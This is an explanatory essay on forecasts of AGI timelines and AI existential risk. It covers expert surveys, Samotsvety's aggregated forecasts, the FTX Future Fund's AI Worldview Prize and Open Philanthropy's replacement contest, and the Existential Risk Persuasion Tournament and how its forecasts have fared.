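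Alexander's explanation is that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever year it is. This resembles Platt's law about strong AI. If they always did this, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, and if they never did, the dates would have changed only in response to real news. The median change was three years. The good results of the 2016 survey may therefore be partly luck, because tasks that sounded about six years away happened to take about six years. Respondents also predicted the order of events poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI achieved.

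The large revision came a year later, in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The date for HLMI fell to 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 figure, which AI Impacts by then gave as 2060. The date for full automation of labour fell by 48 years, to 2116, so the two versions of the question still gave dates 69 years apart. AI Impacts had recruited from twice as many venues as in 2022 and paid people $50 to take part, so the samples were not quite alike, but that difference seems unlikely to explain so large a shift.

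### Samotsvety's forecasts

In September 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety published its own probabilities. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland had started the group as a team on the forecasting site INFER, then invited others with strong records, mostly from a similar site, Good Judgment Open. A few members were superforecasters, and about five had some expertise in AI. Most had read a long report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks.

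Eleven members made forecasts. Some had come to the group through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism (EA), a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining.

| Question | All 11 | The 5 less involved in EA | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
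| TAI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two forecasts assume that no other catastrophe comes first. The five gave roughly the same dates as the whole group, but their risk estimate was only a little over half the whole group's estimate. Involvement in EA therefore seems more closely linked to beliefs about danger than to beliefs about timing, but with only five people, one or two unusual forecasts could produce that difference.

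The method of combining forecasts matters when individual answers range from 4% to 98%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 4. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which is then converted back into a probability. Using odds gives more weight to confident forecasts, since moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds but hardly changes an ordinary average. Dropping the extremes keeps one very confident person from dominating the result.

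For its next round, in January 2023, Samotsvety published all the individual forecasts, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Eight members gave probabilities of AGI by 2030 of 0.39, 0.28, 0.26, 0.35, 0.40, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.23. This time the group did not drop the extremes.

Odds: 0.639, 0.389, 0.351, 0.538, 0.667, 0.493, 0.250, 0.299

Product of the odds: 0.00115

Eighth root: 0.429

Probability: 0.429 / 1.429 = 0.30

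The ordinary average is 0.305, and dropping 0.20 and 0.40 first would also give 0.30. The method makes almost no difference here because the eight forecasters broadly agreed.

Epoch had asked for this second round for its review of AI timelines. The forecasters' median dates for AGI ran from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041, whereas in September the group had given AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042. Samotsvety attributed the change to more time to think, less reliance on base rates such as Laplace's rule, and experience with the latest AI systems. But the definition had also changed. In September, AGI meant AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, while in January it meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could also consult experts. An AI system might pass such a test years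 before it transformed the economy, so the easier definition may explain some of the apparent shift. It is hard to know how much, because the group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition.

Lifland said he gave little weight to the other public forecasts. He thought most AI researchers held incoherent views because they did not see forecasting powerful AI as part of their job. He argued that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions and lets anyone take part, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He ranked Samotsvety above a superforecaster aggregate, though he admitted he was biased in that comparison, and below individuals such as Cotra and Carlsmith who had spent far longer on the question.

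The survey's milestone results support his low opinion of researchers' forecasts. They give little support to Samotsvety's forecasts, since the group's track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts for 2043 or 2100, and reading one long report about AI risk might bias a group as easily as inform it.

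### The AI Worldview Prize

Three of Samotsvety's five questions had come from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 23 September the foundation's grant-making programme, the Future Fund, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind on nearly the same questions. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, explained that its interest in AI rested on difficult judgments that outsiders had not examined enough, and that a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

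The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he described them as betting odds he would consider fair.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | moving it to 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | moving it to 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
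| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | moving it to 30% | not offered |

Beckstead defined AGI by describing a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems were transforming the world as profoundly as such programs would, even if they could not do every job.

His timeline blended several simple models. He thought the chance of AGI arriving in any given year was highest when he wrote and would fall steadily to about half that level by 2100. Spreading a 60% chance over the period in this way gives about 1% a year at the start and roughly 20% before 2043, which matches his table.

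Other forecasters had already given probabilities beyond Beckstead's thresholds. Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe was above his 35% threshold, though it covered any such catastrophe caused by AI, not only loss of control. Cotra's new median of 2040 for TAI implied a probability of more than 45% by 2043. Neither could win because only new work was eligible, and Beckstead clearly did not think a respected forecaster's number was enough to change his mind.

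The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions or the standard critique of Beckstead's position. Since entrants might doubt that a fund would admit to having wasted tens of millions of dollars, Good Judgment Inc. would also choose a panel of superforecasters to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and said he thought of them as a lay jury.

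### Criticism of the prize

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. Oliver Habryka replied that he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs that would alter his conclusion if they changed. Habryka had started writing a case for higher risk, but suspected Beckstead had already read most of the arguments in it. Beckstead pointed to Carlsmith's report, which breaks the risk into a series of premises, and said a good argument for changing the probability of any premise would probably change his view.

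The blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect to persuade the fund when paid experts had not. Beckstead relied on reports by Tom Davidson, and Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of them. Nostalgebraist read all three reviews of the "semi-informative priors" report as strongly negative. Of the three economists who reviewed the final version of Davidson's report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, two thought such growth very unlikely, and one of those two put the chance at "Like 0% low."

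Davidson answered that he had published a response to every review. He also thought that two of the three reviews of the first report objected to its precision and its use of a single probability, without saying that the estimate was too high or too low. That is a fair reading, but it does little to defend the prize, because Beckstead was offering $500,000 for moving one number from 20% to 10%, and those reviewers distrusted that kind of precision.

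Other readers thought the rules would attract the wrong entries. One said three months was too short for anyone who didn't already have an argument ready. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the post's style and choice of references would put off people outside the EA community. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for judges who were less worried about AI. Michael Dickens pointed out that Beckstead had said the fund might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI altogether, but nobody could win by showing this, because the prizes depended on three probabilities. Beckstead replied that this was an experiment and that he had wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge cleanly.

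Sempere, of Samotsvety, objected to the thresholds. Two entries might together move Beckstead past a threshold when neither would alone, and an entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to omit one side. Sempere suggested paying in proportion to how far each entry moved the probabilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an EA researcher, replied that a change a tenth as large is worth much less than a tenth as much. Suppose a funder divides its money equally between preparing for early AGI and for late AGI. If it becomes one percentage point more confident in early AGI, it moves 1% of its budget to a use about 1% better. If it becomes ten points more confident, it moves 10% to a use about 10% better, which gains a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large changes might be much more valuable, but still thought that paying for information would distort entries less than paying for changed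 minds.

Another reader suggested rewarding work that made the fund more confident in its existing views, since this could also affect how much it spent. Beckstead thought that would be hard to explain simply, and that the best test of a view was to see the strongest arguments against it. A more basic objection was that a large prize might draw people into forecasting who would otherwise have worked on making AI safe. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* expressed similar doubts about AI forecasting in general and about this prize.

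### The collapse of FTX and the replacement contest

The fund never awarded a prize. On 10 November, six weeks before the deadline, its whole team resigned, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that had funded them. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead wrote in a note added to the announcement that the prizes would very probably never be paid. AI Impacts also lost money it had expected from the fund for its survey.

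Open Philanthropy then said it would run its own contest so that people's work would not go to waste, and accepted anything posted since 23 September. The contest opened in March 2023 with a total of $225,000 for six winners, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize. One of its two questions was again the probability of AGI by 2043.

One team of entrants, who did not win, put that probability at 0.4%. They divided the route to AGI into steps involving software, hardware and politics, estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the estimates, which ranged from 16% to 95%. This method is very sensitive to its inputs. Ten steps at 58% each give 0.4%, while ten at 80% give 11%. Every step also has to be necessary, and because the steps are related, it is hard to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming success in the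 earlier ones. If researchers had already worked out how to build AGI, for example, investors would be far more willing to pay for the chips. Under the Future Fund's rules, persuading Beckstead of a figure this low would have earned $1.5 million.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap beyond its developers' control. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 each, Wheaton for estimating a less than 1% chance that AI systems become deceptive by default and Freitas-Groff for estimating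 the risk of an AI takeover from historical comparisons. Third prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, for a paper on how uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of AI risk.

Most of the winning entries argued for later dates or lower risk than people who worried about AI tended to expect. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and Schukraft thought that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave a $75,000 award for work that it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The award went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before FTX collapsed.

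## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how its forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to find out how likely experts and accurate forecasters thought various global disasters were, and whether argument would bring the two groups closer together. In summer 2021, Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, applied for a grant to run it with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters. Karger explained their reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, *#200*, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of existential risks, which people often cited although the numbers were one person's judgments. After Covid-19 arrived, some people also claimed to have predicted something like it. Karger and Tetlock could not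 find a systematic survey of what a large group thought about all these risks, so they set out to make one.

### Participants and stages

The tournament had 169 participants and closed on 31 October 2022. Williams, in FRI's post on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar's companion post on AI risk reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

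The experts worked on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. FRI recruited them by contacting laboratories, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on, then chose from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the group a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

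Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everybody had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also had to explain their answers, and FRI paid prizes to the people whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

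### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside to reward accuracy later. It used a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. One common rule of this kind charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects this penalty for reporting 20%:

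0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Reporting either 10% or 30% would raise the expected penalty to 0.17.

This doesn't work for questions about 2100, since few people care about a small bonus paid in 78 years. For these questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock had argued for in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Each participant gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. FRI rewarded participants when these two predictions were close to the groups' actual answers.

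The method depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger says that people asked to predict a random passer-by's answer to a hard question might sensibly put 50%, whatever they think themselves. Predicting careful forecasters' answers gives them a reason to look for the evidence those forecasters would use. FRI's researchers had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. One third got no reward for accuracy, one third were rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and one third had to predict superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first.

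Reciprocal scoring measures only how well people predict each other's opinions. If a group is wrong, people score well by predicting its mistake. In the XPT, superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

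People with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people. Treating their figure as a corrected version of the 3% would be a mistake. The XPT's headline results are participants' own probabilities, which earned them no direct reward.

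### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the results in July 2023. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

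The two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. The experts in this table are AI specialists.

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

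The disagreement about AI extinction was less unusual as a ratio. AI experts' estimate was about eight times as high as superforecasters', and nuclear experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as high. But experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability, since they give the same answer as superforecasters when there is a historical rate to start from.

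Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts suggests that they expected roughly one in six AI catastrophes to cause extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes.

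Many of the arguments for a low extinction risk were about how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Some participants also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look dangerous. Others replied that companies and governments would hand over control anyway because doing so would be much more efficient, and that a hostile system might only need to succeed once. The XPT's definitions leave out an outcome that worries many people, in which AI takes permanent control but leaves most of humanity alive, so its figures are hard to compare with Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover.

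In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so different timelines can't explain most of the gap between the groups. They agreed more about where to direct resources. Both gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

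All these small probabilities may depend on how FRI asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 2%. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true odds, and their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest number, which suggests that some were picking the lowest number available. An FRI employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less suggestible, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that an effect this large could shrink a thousandfold and still matter a great deal. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

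### Why few people changed their minds

At the start of the tournament, AI experts put the probability of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points because the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters did. Karger gave even this convergence little weight because the statistical test treats forecasts as independent, and the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

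Participants blamed the format for some of this. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls because they had never had a discussion in a comment thread that changed anyone's mind. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall.

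Better discussion doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. FRI later brought together 22 people, some who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others who put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, so much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come.

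Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. People don't learn from each other's evidence as ideal reasoners would. They look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when there is little risk that events will prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their forecasts would show the same pattern if they had understood something about the long run that others had missed, but that might not explain why they overestimated others' worry.

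### Forecasts of when AGI would arrive

Far fewer people answered the questions about timelines. FRI defined "advanced AI" as one system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 among the 32 to 34 superforecasters who answered, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Among the nine AI experts who answered, it was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. The strict Metaculus question has harder criteria, yet its median was 2040 on the day the XPT closed.

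Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters (27 to 32 of them) gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them.

The survey after the tournament produced much later dates. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. FRI now defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. The median chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, was 3.8%. Superforecasters also gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, although the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Many participants seem to have had no settled view.

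Some of the XPT's shorter-term questions match inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' medians and got about a 3% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs give about 8%, 46% and 78%.

Most of the difference comes from spending and the price of computation. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computation, while Cotra had expected $1 billion in 2025. Their forecasts imply that this spending would then double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million by 2050. They also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but FRI had asked only about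 image recognition.

With these inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, nine times the probability superforecasters gave when asked about TAI directly. But they supplied only some of the model's numbers. The estimate of how much compute TAI needs was Cotra's, and Hadshar thought the superforecasters would probably have rejected it, along with other assumptions of the model. Being able to afford a training run is also much easier than achieving 15% growth in a year, which would require AI to spread through the whole economy.

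The spending forecast failed quickly. By 2023, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run was already above $35 million. Hadshar found it striking that superforecasters had missed by so much despite forecasting two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date. Many had started from their estimates of current costs and added a modest increase. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* treats the failure as a reason to give little weight to their longer-run forecasts of computing prices too. That seems fair for the model's inputs, though one can infer little from it about the risk of extinction.

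### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the XPT's forecasts closed. It had built the chatbot from a model it finished training in early 2022, so most of the underlying ability existed while the participants were still arguing. The news was the demand for it, with a million people signing up within five days.

This matters most for the forecasts of spending, because a popular product gives companies a reason to pay for bigger training runs. It also weakens one of Cotra's two reasons for later dates, the shortage of valuable uses for language models. It matters much less for the forecasts of extinction, which depended on whether people could control far more capable systems and whether people would give those systems power.

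FRI's follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants may have answered it after ChatGPT was released. The median superforecaster still gave TAI less than a 4% chance by 2070. Since the medians combine answers from before and after the release, they can't show whether it changed anyone's forecast.

### The 2025 assessment

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published an analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was gold-level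 performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages are the column totals, 38.9 and 98.5, divided by four. Experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did, but they too thought all four were unlikely. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so these are not really separate failures. Participants also had a warning from Steinhardt's results, which came out while the XPT was running and showed forecasters making the same mistake on two of the same benchmarks.

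Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters did but climate technology less accurately, because they expected faster progress in both fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

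Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of XPT participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the third percentile.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

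FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the various risks were all close to zero. A year earlier, Karger had expected an unclear result because the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts. The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' slow timelines, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.4% or 3%.

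### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions about American spending on computer research and development, the share of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work, and software and information services as a share of American GDP. These measures may be a better guide than benchmarks to whether AI is changing the economy. There are also questions about hydrogen, carbon capture, global temperature, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

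The Bostrom question gives the sharpest test of the two groups' timelines. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine; if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%). The outcome depends on one philosopher's judgment, and the experts' figure comes from five people.

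Karger has said he would now ask fewer questions, structure the debates more and recruit experts from a clearly defined population. For a later study of nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed about 100 experts instead of asking them to argue online for four months. In November 2025, FRI introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects experts' forecasts of AI progress. The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, so their answers don't reflect later events.
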